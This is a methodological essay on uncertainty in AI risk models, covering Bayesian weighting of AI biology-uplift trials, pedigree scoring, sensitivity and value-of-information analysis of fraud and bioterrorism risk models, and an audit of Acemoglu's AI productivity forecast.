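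Of the core-task and single-task success rates in Hong and colleagues' paper, only cell culture among regular attenders differed significantly between the groups, with a ratio of 1.28 and a p-value of 0.025. But the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and this result would miss the 0.0125 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks they had listed as secondary outcomes. The comparison also leaves out people who dropped out, so the remaining groups may differ despite random assignment. Among all volunteers, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.25, but it was not significant. An analyst who needs a cell-culture input should use the 1.25 and its interval rather than the 1.28.

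### A pilot that points the other way

A smaller study shows how dramatic an early positive figure can look. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard three-day procedure. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used only the internet.

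On the first attempt, three people with AI and one person without it completed the procedure, a ratio of 3. When people who had failed could try again, the totals rose to four and three, a ratio of 1.3. If success also requires that a laboratory test confirm the product, the totals are three and two, a ratio of 1.5. A rough 95% interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.45 to 20.

Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results consistent with uplift and say that measuring its size would take more participants. They do not offer any of these ratios as an estimate, but a later author could easily do so. The claim "AI tripled novices' success in a government laboratory" would accurately describe five people's first attempts, but the tripling would be a very poor model input.

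### Combining the trial with a prior

An analyst can avoid both errors by combining the trial's estimate of the ratio with what she believed about the ratio beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, the earlier belief, written as a range or distribution, is called the prior. The combined result is called the posterior, and it gives more weight to whichever of the two is more precise.

The calculation for ratios is easiest with natural logarithms. A ratio of 1, which means no effect, becomes 0, while halving and doubling become −0.69 and +0.69, equally far from 0.

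1. **Describe the trial.** The logarithm of 0.79 is −0.24. On the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval is about 2.40 wide. Dividing that by 3.92 gives the standard error, 0.61, which measures the trial's imprecision.
2. **Choose a prior.** For illustration, take a ratio of 2, whose logarithm is 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.7. This prior has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 7.9.
3. **Calculate the weights.** Each source's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error or standard deviation. The trial gets 1 ÷ 0.61², or 2.69, and the prior gets 1 ÷ 0.7², or 2.04.
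4. **Take the weighted average.** (2.69 × −0.24 + 2.04 × 0.69) ÷ (2.69 + 2.04) = 0.16. The new standard deviation is 1 divided by the square root of 4.73, or 0.46.
5. **Convert back to a ratio.** The central value is about 1.2, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 2.9.

The trial lowers the central value from 2 to 1.2. It also reduces the probability that AI multiplied success by more than 5, from roughly 10% under the prior to below 0.1%.

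This result applies to the AI systems of mid-2025. Someone modelling newer systems might consider the trial only partly relevant and give it a quarter of its weight, 0.67 instead of 2.69. This is the same as doubling its standard error, or treating the 153 volunteers as about 38. The central value then rises to 1.6, with an interval from 0.48 to 5.2.

The table repeats both calculations with a more sceptical prior, centred on no effect.

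| Prior (standard deviation 0.7) | Weight given to the trial | Central ratio | 95% interval | Chance that AI at least doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 2 | None | 2.0 | 0.51 to 7.9 | 50% |
| Ratio of 2 | Full | 1.2 | 0.48 to 2.9 | 12% |
| Ratio of 2 | One quarter | 1.6 | 0.48 to 5.2 | 35% |
| Ratio of 1 | Full | 0.87 | 0.35 to 2.1 | 4% |
| Ratio of 1 | One quarter | 0.94 | 0.29 to 3.1 | 11% |

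The prior and the weight are both judgements. The researchers' own planning figures imply a ratio of about 2.1, and the experts and forecasters surveyed for a companion study expected much the same, so 2 is a reasonable summary of opinion before the trial. Those expectations may have been too optimistic about what AI could do, and a reader who thinks so can start from 1. Nothing in the trial shows that a quarter is the right weight. A weight of half would give a central value of 1.4.

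Giving a study less weight moves the estimate towards the prior, which is not necessarily the cautious choice. Here it raises the estimated risk, but with a prior centred on no effect it would move the estimate towards no effect. In both cases the modeller relies more on her own opinion, so she should show readers what that opinion was.

A lower weight also reflects only doubt about relevance, not the direction in which newer systems differ. A modeller with evidence that newer systems help novices more should move the central value and explain why, instead of relying on a lower weight.

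The central values in the table are medians, but an expected-harm formula needs averages. Because a ratio can rise much further above 1 than it can fall below it, the average is higher than the median: about 1.3 instead of 1.2 at full weight, and 1.9 instead of 1.6 at quarter weight. An analyst who enters only the median will therefore understate expected harm. A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this error if the modeller enters the whole distribution.

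With only nine successes, the bell curve on the logarithmic scale is a rough approximation, and a statistician would model the counts directly. The result also depends on the starting ratio. Using the pooled estimate of 1.32 for the three core tasks instead of 0.79 gives a central value of 1.4, with an interval from 0.81 to 2.5. It would be a mistake to enter both ratios as if they came from separate studies, because the same volunteers produced them.

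### How GiveWell discounts a single trial

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, has long had to make a similar calculation in public. Much of the case for treating children for intestinal worms depends on evidence that treated children earn more as adults, which comes mainly from follow-ups of one trial in Kenyan schools in the late 1990s. The measured gain in income was large, but the known effects on health seemed too small to explain it.

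GiveWell used the trial's result but discounted it, multiplying the estimated gain by a "replicability adjustment" of 13% in the cost-effectiveness models it published in the early 2020s. A reported income gain of 10% would enter the model as 1.3%. GiveWell revises its models, so anyone who cites the 13% should give the version and check whether a later one has changed it.

The adjustment is a form of the calculation above with a sceptical prior. If the prior is centred on no effect, the trial's estimated effect shrinks by this factor:

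**share of the effect kept = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + trial variance)**

Variance is the square of the standard deviation or standard error. With a prior standard deviation of 0.7 and Hong and colleagues' standard error of 0.61, the share is 57%. The Los Alamos pilot is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.97 for first attempts, so its share is only 34%. This shrinks its ratio of 3 to about 1.5, with an interval from 0.48 to 4.4.

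The percentage applies to the effect, so the analyst should shrink the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back. Multiplying the pilot's ratio of 3 directly by 0.34 would give 1.0, which wrongly removes the effect, and multiplying it by GiveWell's 0.13 would give 0.39, which implies that AI makes people much worse.

Two parts of GiveWell's practice are worth copying. GiveWell puts the discount on its own line in a spreadsheet, so a critic can change it and see how the answer changes. It also makes a separate adjustment for differences in how common and severe worm infections are, so doubt about whether the Kenyan result is true isn't mixed with doubt about whether it applies elsewhere. An AI modeller could likewise use one adjustment for a trial's reliability and another for the age of the system tested.

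The 13% itself does not apply to AI trials, because it is based on GiveWell's views about worms, schooling and income. Using it for AI trials because a respected organisation once chose it would create another fixed input.

### Scoring the quality of an input

A range shows how uncertain a number is, but not why. Two inputs can both run from 0.5 to 3, one because a good trial was small and the other because somebody guessed. NUSAP, a notation that Funtowicz and Ravetz introduced in 1990 for uncertain numbers in policy, records the reason as well. The letters stand for numeral (the value), unit, spread (the range), assessment (a judgement of the number's reliability) and pedigree (how somebody produced it).

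In later work on environmental models, Van der Sluijs and colleagues scored pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. The scores below use four of those criteria to rate the 0.79 as an input for estimating how today's AI systems change a would-be attacker's chance of success. They are illustrative, and another assessor might reasonably change each by a point.

| Criterion | Question | Score | Reason |
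|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | How close is the thing measured to the thing needed? | 1 | Paid novices did separate tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, with systems from 2025 |
| Empirical basis | How much direct measurement is there? | 3 | The researchers counted successes directly, but saw few of them |
| Method | How sound was the procedure? | 4 | Random assignment, blinded judging and a plan registered in advance |
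| Validation | Has anyone checked the result independently? | 1 | One pilot, with a different task and system |

The total is 9 out of 16, but the separate scores are more informative because they show that the weakest point is the difference between the trial and the situation in the model. A larger repeat of the same trial would do little to fix that. The Longterm Wiki's uplift factor, an untested conversion of plan scores, would get perhaps 2 out of 16, but a reader could not tell that from its narrow range.

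A modeller cannot tell from pedigree scores alone how much wider a range should be. Some databases used in life-cycle assessment, which estimates the environmental effects of products, convert poor scores into extra variance by a fixed rule. AI risk modelling has no record of past estimates from which to derive such a rule. For now, a modeller can use the scores to justify giving a trial less weight, but she has to decide how much less.

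### What to ask of the next trial

Much of this work would be easier if researchers reported their results with modellers in mind. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines on design and reporting. Among other things, they ask authors to:

- give the effect in its original units, with a 95% interval and the exact p-value;
- name one main outcome before the trial and report any departure from the plan;
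- define the people, tasks and AI systems to which the result applies, and say where readers should not extend it;
- show whether the result changes under other reasonable analyses.

The document also includes a template for stating a finding in a single sentence. For Hong and colleagues' main outcome, it would read roughly like this: among novices attempting three laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to the leading models of mid-2025 multiplied the completion rate by an estimated 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) compared with the internet alone; any broader claim needs further evidence. Pasting that sentence next to the number in a spreadsheet takes a modeller a few seconds and prevents most of the loss of detail that occurs when a figure passes from one document to the next.

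The guidelines propose a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false alarms. This recommendation needs care. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) warns that a stricter threshold lowers power and can make inflated estimates worse. In a trial as imprecise as Hong and colleagues', a ratio would have to reach about 4.8 to pass a one-sided test at 0.005, so if the true ratio were 1.5, any result that passed would be a severe overestimate.

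The guidelines partly address this by calling for samples large enough for the stricter threshold. For the moderate effects they suggest assuming, 80% power requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group. They also ask authors to treat p-values as a matter of degree. If researchers adopt the threshold without the larger samples, though, they will publish fewer false positives but more exaggerated effects. The framework is new, and it states that no one has yet tested whether following it improves research.

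Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies. They say volunteers differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a single test to be conclusive. They also doubt that regulators currently need a go-or-no-go answer. They would prefer researchers to record in detail what people do at each stage, what mistakes they make and how they use the AI system. While preparing the pilot, for instance, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and voice often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

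They are right that a pass-or-fail test is a poor goal for a study of ten people. Their pilot also shows how hard it is to choose a task of suitable difficulty. Three of the five people without AI eventually completed the task with some help from experts, which left little room for AI to improve the completion rate. Hong and colleagues' core tasks, by contrast, were so hard that hardly anyone finished. In both studies, detailed records of each stage provide more information than the number of people who finished.

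Variation between people is a reason to use larger samples and random assignment, but measurement is still worthwhile. A modeller needs to know how much AI changes the chance of success, and an estimate with an interval provides that without a significance test. The descriptive records are useful for checking the model's structure. If AI mainly helps people get started, as the stage-by-stage results of the larger trial suggest, it may increase the number of attempts more than the chance that each attempt succeeds. A modeller who applied the whole uplift to the chance of success would then be changing the wrong factor, even if she had calculated the range carefully.

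## Testing how much a risk estimate depends on one input

Once every input has a range, a modeller needs to know which ranges matter. The usual tool is sensitivity analysis, which *Sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Pianosi, Beven and colleagues) describes as tracing variation in a model's output back to variation in its inputs. Uncertainty analysis instead estimates how uncertain the output is overall. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues) distinguishes the two and stresses that both require inputs to vary over their whole range.

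The fraud ministry's model is small enough to show each method. Suppose the ministry has replaced its fixed values with these ranges:

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 1,150 to 3,460 | 3 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.32 million to $3.2 million | 10 |
| Chance of success with AI | 3% | 0.55% to 16% | 30 |

The range for the chance of success is wide because it covers both the trial's imprecision and doubt about whether volunteers resemble criminals. The three inputs are independent and lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Multiplying their central values gives $60 million a year, as before.

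### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves one input to the bottom and then the top of its range while the others stay at their central values. A tornado chart draws the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, which gives it a funnel shape. The ministry's chart would contain these bars:

| Input moved | Yearly harm at the bottom of its range | Yearly harm at the top |
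|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | $11 million | $329 million |
| Damage per success | $19 million | $190 million |
| Attempts per year | $35 million | $104 million |

The chart is quick to make, ranks the inputs correctly here, and will reveal a misplaced sign in a formula. But it shows the effect of changing only one input at a time. Raising the damage per success from $1 million to $3.2 million adds about $130 million when the chance of success is 3%, and about $710 million when it is 16%. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Risk models usually have interactions because they multiply their inputs, whereas a model that only adds them has none.

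*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls varying one input at a time the most popular method in the literature and offers a geometric argument against it. If each input runs from 0 to 1, all combinations of three inputs fill a cube. The method tests only points inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 52% of the cube with three inputs, but the equivalent ball fills only 8% of the space with six inputs and 0.25% with ten. The argument somewhat overstates how much the method misses when extreme combinations are improbable, as they are when inputs follow bell-shaped distributions. It also leaves out a further gap, because the method tests only a few lines within the ball.

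Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly.

### Varying everything at once

A Monte Carlo simulation varies all three inputs in every run. When the estimate is a product of lognormal inputs, a modeller can also calculate its range by hand. The ministry's 90% range for yearly harm runs from about $7 million to $503 million, a 70-fold spread that is wider than any of the tornado bars. Setting all three inputs to the top of their ranges would give $1.8 billion, but fewer than 1 run in 200 would exceed that.

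The average across all runs is $138 million, more than twice the central figure of $60 million, because a few very bad years raise the average. A simulation gives this average and spread but does not by itself identify which input is responsible for them.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance-based methods do identify it. They are easiest to follow on the logarithmic scale, where a product becomes a sum and the variances of independent inputs simply add up. If *r* is the top of an input's 90% range divided by the bottom, then:

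**input's share of the variance = (ln *r*)² ÷ sum of (ln *r*)² over all inputs**

For ranges of 3, 10 and 30, the squared logarithms are 1.21, 5.30 and 11.57, which add up to 18.08. Attempts therefore contribute about 7% of the variance, damage 29% and the chance of success 64%. The combined range has a width of about 70, which is *e* raised to the square root of 18.08.

Now suppose an analyst enters the chance of success as a fixed 3%. The remaining squared logarithms add up to 6.51, so the range shrinks from 70-fold to 13-fold and now runs from $17 million to $215 million. The estimate looks much more precise, although the analyst has no new evidence about fraud. If the original ranges were right, the new "90%" range has only about a 68% chance of containing the true figure. The average also falls, from $138 million to $81 million, because the fixed value removes the cases in which AI makes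 fraud far more successful.

Fixing the number of attempts instead would narrow the range only from 70-fold to 61-fold. Fixing an input can therefore be harmless or seriously misleading, and the modeller cannot tell which without first giving that input a range of values.

Few models are simple products, so modellers use more general measures named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let *Y* be the output and *Xᵢ* one input:

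**first-order index = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) ÷ Var(*Y*)**

**total index = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | all inputs except *Xᵢ*]) ÷ Var(*Y*)**

Var means variance, E means average, and the vertical bar means "given". To compute the first-order index for the chance of success, the modeller holds that chance at one value, averages the harm over the other inputs, and repeats this for many values. The index measures how much those averages vary, as a share of the total variance in harm. This is the share that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true chance of success. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true values of all the other inputs. It includes every interaction that involves the chance of success.

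| Input | Both indices, logarithm of harm | First-order index, harm in dollars | Total index, harm in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 7% | 3% | 13% |
| Damage per success | 29% | 15% | 48% |
| Chance of success | 64% | 44% | 81% |

In dollars, the first-order indices add up to 62%, and interactions between inputs account for the other 38% of the variance. On the logarithmic scale there are no interactions, so each input's first-order index equals its total index. An author who reports an index should therefore say which scale it refers to, because readers who want the right order of magnitude need the logarithmic scale and those who must budget for losses need dollars.

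The total index is the better guide to whether an input can safely stay fixed. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, gives one of the method's main purposes as finding inputs with so little influence that a modeller may fix or remove them. The calculation takes little computing time for small models. A common procedure takes two independent sets of random draws and swaps one input at a time between them. With six inputs and 10,000 draws in each set, this requires 80,000 runs of the model. The same methods would work for Murray and colleagues' cyber models or the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast of AI's effect on productivity.

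### A real model with six inputs

The openly stated 10-percentage-point assumption mentioned earlier comes from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. Righetti's model covers only epidemics that one to five people start deliberately, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

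The model multiplies six inputs to get expected deaths per year. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else.

| Input | Baseline (biology doctorates / science graduates / others) | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people with enough money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | High | US degree and wealth statistics, scaled up to the world |
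| Laboratory success | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | Low | Two expert surveys and error rates in other fields |
| Operational success | 67% / 26% / 26% | Medium | Records of past plots, and a survey |
| Intention, per million people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | Low | Past cases, other rare violence, and a survey |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | Low | Private conversations with experts, and a 2016 consultancy report |
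| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | High | Data on natural epidemics |

With 100,000 Monte Carlo runs, Righetti estimates a yearly probability of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He attributes the width of his ranges mainly to two inputs, intention among people with biology doctorates and the most severe epidemics. Comparing the squared logarithms of his published ranges gives the same result. For expected deaths caused by people with biology doctorates, intention and deaths per epidemic each account for about 38% of the variance. The number of people and laboratory success account for about 10% each, and the other two inputs together account for the remaining 5%.

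Righetti says that he set the overall value of every input by subjective judgement, after comparing several kinds of evidence. But some of these judgements are based on much thinner evidence than others.

**Intention.** Nobody has measured how many people would try to start an epidemic if they could. One of Righetti's comparisons uses a single researcher's database of past cases, which suggests about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. Another uses plots to assassinate US presidents, which he puts at 32 per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. That denominator needs checking, because the 32 plots date from after the Second World War and the US population accumulates 400 million person-years in less than two years. Unless he means a much smaller group, the rate should be about fifty times lower. His final value for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies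 between the two comparisons, so the second may have raised it considerably. He gave less weight to a survey of experts and forecasters because some answers seemed unreasonably high to him.

Righetti cites three sources for deaths per epidemic, but one of them adjusts the data of another, a study of epidemics since 1600. His estimates of the average also depend heavily on extreme cases. Most are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

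Righetti estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying three probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%. The product is 16%, and he enters roughly 20%. He withholds some details because they are sensitive, which is reasonable but means that most readers cannot trace the number.

The operational success rate for science graduates is 50% in the text, 26% in the body tables and 33% in the executive summary. The summary tables also label this row as the share of people the authorities would catch or stop, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. A reader who took the label literally would get the effect of better policing backwards.

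### How much of the increase comes from one input?

Righetti then considers a scenario in which AI systems pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task from 1% to 11%. In the second, AI helps such people write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. In this scenario, the estimated yearly probability of an epidemic rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%.

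In Righetti's model, an epidemic becomes seven times as likely when several inputs change together. He adds 10 points to laboratory success among science graduates, doubles it among people with biology doctorates, raises it tenfold among people without science degrees, and doubles intention in both of the less expert groups. Multiplying the central values in his tables separates these effects.

| Change from the baseline | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
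|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates only | 0.47% |
| Intention doubles in the two less expert groups, and nothing else changes | 0.20% |
| Laboratory success rises in all three groups | 0.69% |
| All of these changes | 1.14% |

The first and last rows are close to Righetti's simulated results of 0.15% and 1.05%, so the shortcut works well enough here. The change from 1% to 11% by itself roughly triples the probability and accounts for about a third of the total increase. The second test changes nothing because Righetti leaves operational success unchanged. He assumes that the additional people would start out less capable and that AI's help would roughly make up for it.

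The table also shows an interaction that a tornado chart would not. Doubling intention adds only 0.04 percentage points at the baseline, but 0.45 points once more people have the laboratory skill. Righetti found the same pattern when he simulated larger changes among science graduates. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when he raised only laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raised only intention, to 1 per million. They exceeded 100,000 when he raised both.

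An input's influence can differ between scenarios, so testing only the baseline can make an important input look minor. At the baseline, biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the probability, so it matters little whether operational success among science graduates is 26% or 50%. Using 50% for both of the less expert groups raises the total from 0.16% to 0.20%. In the AI scenario, science graduates alone account for 60% of the probability, and the same change raises the total from 1.1% to 2.0%.

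### Two pairs of probabilities for one report

According to its web page, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that the probability might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report's abstract gives these figures as 0.15% and 1.0%.

The abstract gives Righetti's own estimate. The web page's figures match the median estimates of eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records), made after they read a draft. Their 90% ranges were 0.01% to 1% for the baseline and 0.1% to 3.3% for the scenario.

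The web page's other figures match neither estimate. It equates the change with about 10,000 deaths a year, or $120 billion. Righetti's own figures imply 12,000 additional deaths, or about $100 billion, and the reviewers' medians imply 6,000. The web page may summarise an earlier draft. An analyst who copies 0.6% from it and attributes the figure to Righetti will cite the wrong estimate. The error is small compared with a range from 0.15% to 13%, but someone who later compares the two documents could wrongly conclude that Righetti had revised the estimate.

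### When a better study is worth paying for

A sensitive input is an obvious candidate for more research. *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists finding where new data would reduce uncertainty most as another purpose of the method. But less uncertainty is useful to a decision-maker only if it could lead to a different decision. Decision analysts measure this as the value of information:

**value of perfect information = average result when the choice comes after learning the true value − average result of the best choice made now**

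Suppose a safeguard would halve fraud in the ministry's country and cost $30 million a year. Average harm is $138 million, so the safeguard saves $69 million on average and the ministry should adopt it. If the true chance of success were below about 2.2%, however, the safeguard would cost more than it saved. The value of learning each input exactly is as follows:

| Input learned exactly | Chance that the decision changes | Value per year |
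|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 39% | $5.2 million |
| Damage per success | 20% | $1.7 million |
| Attempts per year | 1% | $0.03 million |

For each year the decision lasts, the ministry could reasonably spend up to about $5 million to learn the chance of success. A real trial would be worth less, because it would leave some uncertainty and might finish too late.

If the safeguard cost only $3 million, learning the exact chance of success would change the decision less than 1% of the time and be worth about $5,000 a year, even though the chance of success would still contribute 64% of the variance. In that case, the ministry should buy the safeguard and spend its research budget on something else.

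The same reasoning applies to Righetti's scenario. He values a death at $8.75 million, following US government guidance. The bottom of his range is 1,200 expected deaths a year, or about $10 billion in harm. A safeguard that removed a tenth of that harm would be worth about $1 billion a year, so if it cost $100 million, it would still be worthwhile after any plausible refinement of the intention rate. A measure that cost $50 billion a year by keeping useful systems off the market would be worthwhile near Righetti's central estimate if it removed most of the risk, but not near the bottom of his range.

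For an expensive measure like that, the mean matters more than the median. Righetti's figure of 14,000 expected deaths a year in the scenario is the median of his simulated results. If those results are roughly lognormally distributed, the mean is about four times as high, near 60,000. He warned his reviewers that most of the expected damage might come from the extreme end of the distribution.

Righetti concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which he quotes as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His estimate and the reviewers' both put the additional deaths in the thousands, so choosing between them would not change that conclusion. But the definition specifies the size of a harm and not its probability. A 1% chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people averages 10,000 deaths a year, but it is a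 different risk from 10,000 deaths every year. A company has to decide how to treat that difference before a better estimate can help.

A modeller also has to ask whether a study could measure the input. Righetti expects intention to be harder to estimate than the other inputs, although governments may have relevant private information. Laboratory success can be measured in a trial, and he proposes one with 100 science graduates over three months. If the trial had equal groups and found the 10-point difference he imagines, the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 19 points. With his other scenario values unchanged, that interval gives a yearly probability of about 0.6% to 1.7%. The trial would show whether AI had probably crossed his threshold, but most of the 85-fold range in his estimate would remain.

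The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which came out after Righetti's report, gives a first indication. Its results imply that the models of mid-2025 changed the share of volunteers who completed all three core tasks by between roughly −10 and +7 points, so an increase of 10 points looks unlikely for those tasks and volunteers. This should lower a modeller's probability that those models met Righetti's threshold, but it doesn't rule that out, because he specified different tasks and conditions.

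### What sensitivity analysis cannot find

A fixed input has a sensitivity index of zero because the index measures the effect of varying an input. If the ministry's analyst enters the chance of success as a fixed 3%, a Sobol analysis will attribute about 19% of the logarithmic variance to attempts, 81% to damage and none to the chance of success, the number taken from the early trial. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who relies on it to award the next research grant will fund the wrong question. A range that is too narrow also understates the input's importance, though by less.

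A modeller who inherits a model should first list every input that has no range. She can then give these inputs deliberately wide ranges, one at a time, and rerun the analysis for each. If the result barely changes, the fixed value can stay. If it changes a lot, that input needs the work described in the previous sections.

Assumptions about how inputs are related are harder to spot. In Righetti's baseline, the yearly chance of an attack by people with biology doctorates ranges from 0.02% to 6%, a factor of 300. For all three groups combined, it ranges from 0.1% to 8%, a factor of 80. Independent draws would narrow the range this way because they rarely give low values for all three groups at once. But one person judged intention in all three groups from similar evidence. If he overestimated it for one group, he probably overestimated it for the others, so the combined range should be wider.

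The structure of the model may also be wrong. Five of Righetti's eleven reviewers doubted that operational success was a useful input to estimate, and one wrote that it was too intertwined with laboratory success to judge separately. Varying its value between 10% and 70% does not address that objection. To test it, a modeller would have to build a second version that combines or links the two inputs, and compare the results. Likewise, varying the fraud model's risk ratio within its confidence interval would not show how much higher the estimated harm is if AI adds percentage points to the risk instead of multiplying it.

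Righetti gave his reviewers another way to express doubts about the model's structure. After they had entered their own inputs and seen the result, he asked for a final estimate that could differ from it, and several reviewers gave one that did. A large gap between the two figures is a useful warning, but a small one may mean either that the structure is sound or that people who have just worked through a model for several hours find it hard to imagine a different one.

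## Auditing an economic forecast built on early productivity experiments

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity have as few measurements as Righetti had, and they also multiply a few early numbers together. A well-known example is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concludes that AI will raise American productivity by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. He lists all his inputs, so a reader can recalculate the result and trace each number to its study.

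The 0.66% refers to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It rises when people find a way to make the same things with less labour or capital.

### How four inputs make 0.66%

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes cheaper, the whole economy gains roughly in proportion to that activity's share of gross domestic product (GDP):

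**gain in productivity = share of the economy affected × average cost saving there**

If restaurants made up 4% of an economy and a new oven cut their costs by 10%, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.4%. Multiplying the two percentages is an approximation that works best for small savings, because a large fall in cost changes how much people buy.

Acemoglu gets each half of the formula by multiplying two inputs:

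- **Share affected:** tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of the economy, and using AI is profitable for 23% of them. 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6%.
- **Cost saving:** AI cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of total costs. 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. The labour share comes from US national accounts, and the other three inputs come from research that appeared in 2023 and early 2024.

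### The exposed share: 20%

For *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), human annotators and GPT-4 read descriptions of 19,265 job tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and judged whether a language model would let a worker finish each one sooner. By their ratings, workers could do about 15% of tasks significantly faster with a language model alone, and 47–56% with extra software built on top of one. These ratings are opinions about what is technically possible, and the paper doesn't predict when firms will adopt the technology.

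Acemoglu calculated the 20% himself from a more detailed index by Eloundou and colleagues, coded with GPT-4's help, which estimates how much of each task AI could perform. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, grouped the tasks into occupations, and weighted the occupations by their total wages. The cut-off at half is his judgment, though a sensible one for a cautious estimate. An analyst who reuses the 20% should label it "Acemoglu's calculation from Eloundou and colleagues' data".

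### The profitable share: 23%

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked when a firm would save money by replacing workers with computer vision (software that interprets images). They give the example of a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system might do this instead, but it would save only about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to build and run. Comparing costs and savings for 420 vision tasks across US firms of all sizes, they found that automation would save money on tasks that account for 23% of the wages firms pay for such work.

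Acemoglu describes the 23% as the share that firms can profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues describe it as the share worth automating "at today's costs". The two descriptions would match only if systems got no cheaper over the decade, apart from the fall in computing prices that Svanberg and colleagues already assume.

Svanberg and colleagues also simulate what happens if the cost of a whole system falls by 10%, 20% or 50% a year. At 50%, the vision tasks worth automating account for half of the pay for all vision tasks by 2026, while at 10% the share is still below half in 2042. Acemoglu tests a fall of 10% a year, which raises the share to 30% and his forecast to about 0.9%. He calls that decline "quite aggressive", although it is the slowest of the three that Svanberg and colleagues simulate. He reasons that cheaper chips reduce only part of the cost, since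 firms also pay for programmers and data. Svanberg and colleagues make the same point and don't commit to a rate.

The forecast's other departure from its source is the kind of task it covers. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in US businesses, but Acemoglu applies the 23% to tasks worth 20% of the economy, many of which involve language. In a footnote, he concedes that this is "not an innocuous step" and says he had no other source. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* supports the step, arguing that vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects. However, it presents the 23% as its writers' own finding, so it is not an independent check. Svanberg and colleagues expect their economic model to apply to language too, but they note that language systems could be cheaper because language skills carry over more easily between tasks and firms often have plenty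 of text for training. They leave open how many language tasks need no customisation.

The 23% estimate also relies on a single early case study, of a project that predicted time series and did not interpret images. From it, Svanberg and colleagues assume that a custom system costs $1,765,000 in engineering to set up and $242,840 a year to maintain. When they vary engineering costs from one fifth to twice these amounts, and the other costs in the same way, no single change raises the estimate above 33%. It rises to 49% in a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team. It would be 88% if one system could serve every firm in the country, though they doubt that any supplier could sign up that many customers soon.

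Some of the same researchers have since published a lower figure. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) allows firms to automate part of a task, and estimates that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating at firm level. The 11% should not simply replace the 23% in a forecast, because it may already count only the labour that AI displaces, in which case multiplying it by a 27% saving would shrink the same gain twice. The lower figure does show that a new method can halve this input even when the type of AI and the number of tasks stay the same.

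### The cost saving: 27%

Acemoglu discusses three experiments from 2023. Noy and Zhang studied writing, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support, and Peng and colleagues studied programming.

| Study | Participants | Task and AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals with degrees, recruited online | Press releases, short reports and similar pieces, with ChatGPT-3.5 | 40% less time; quality scores up 18% |
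| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,179 agents supporting one software company's customers | Solving customers' problems, with a custom assistant | 14% more problems solved per hour |
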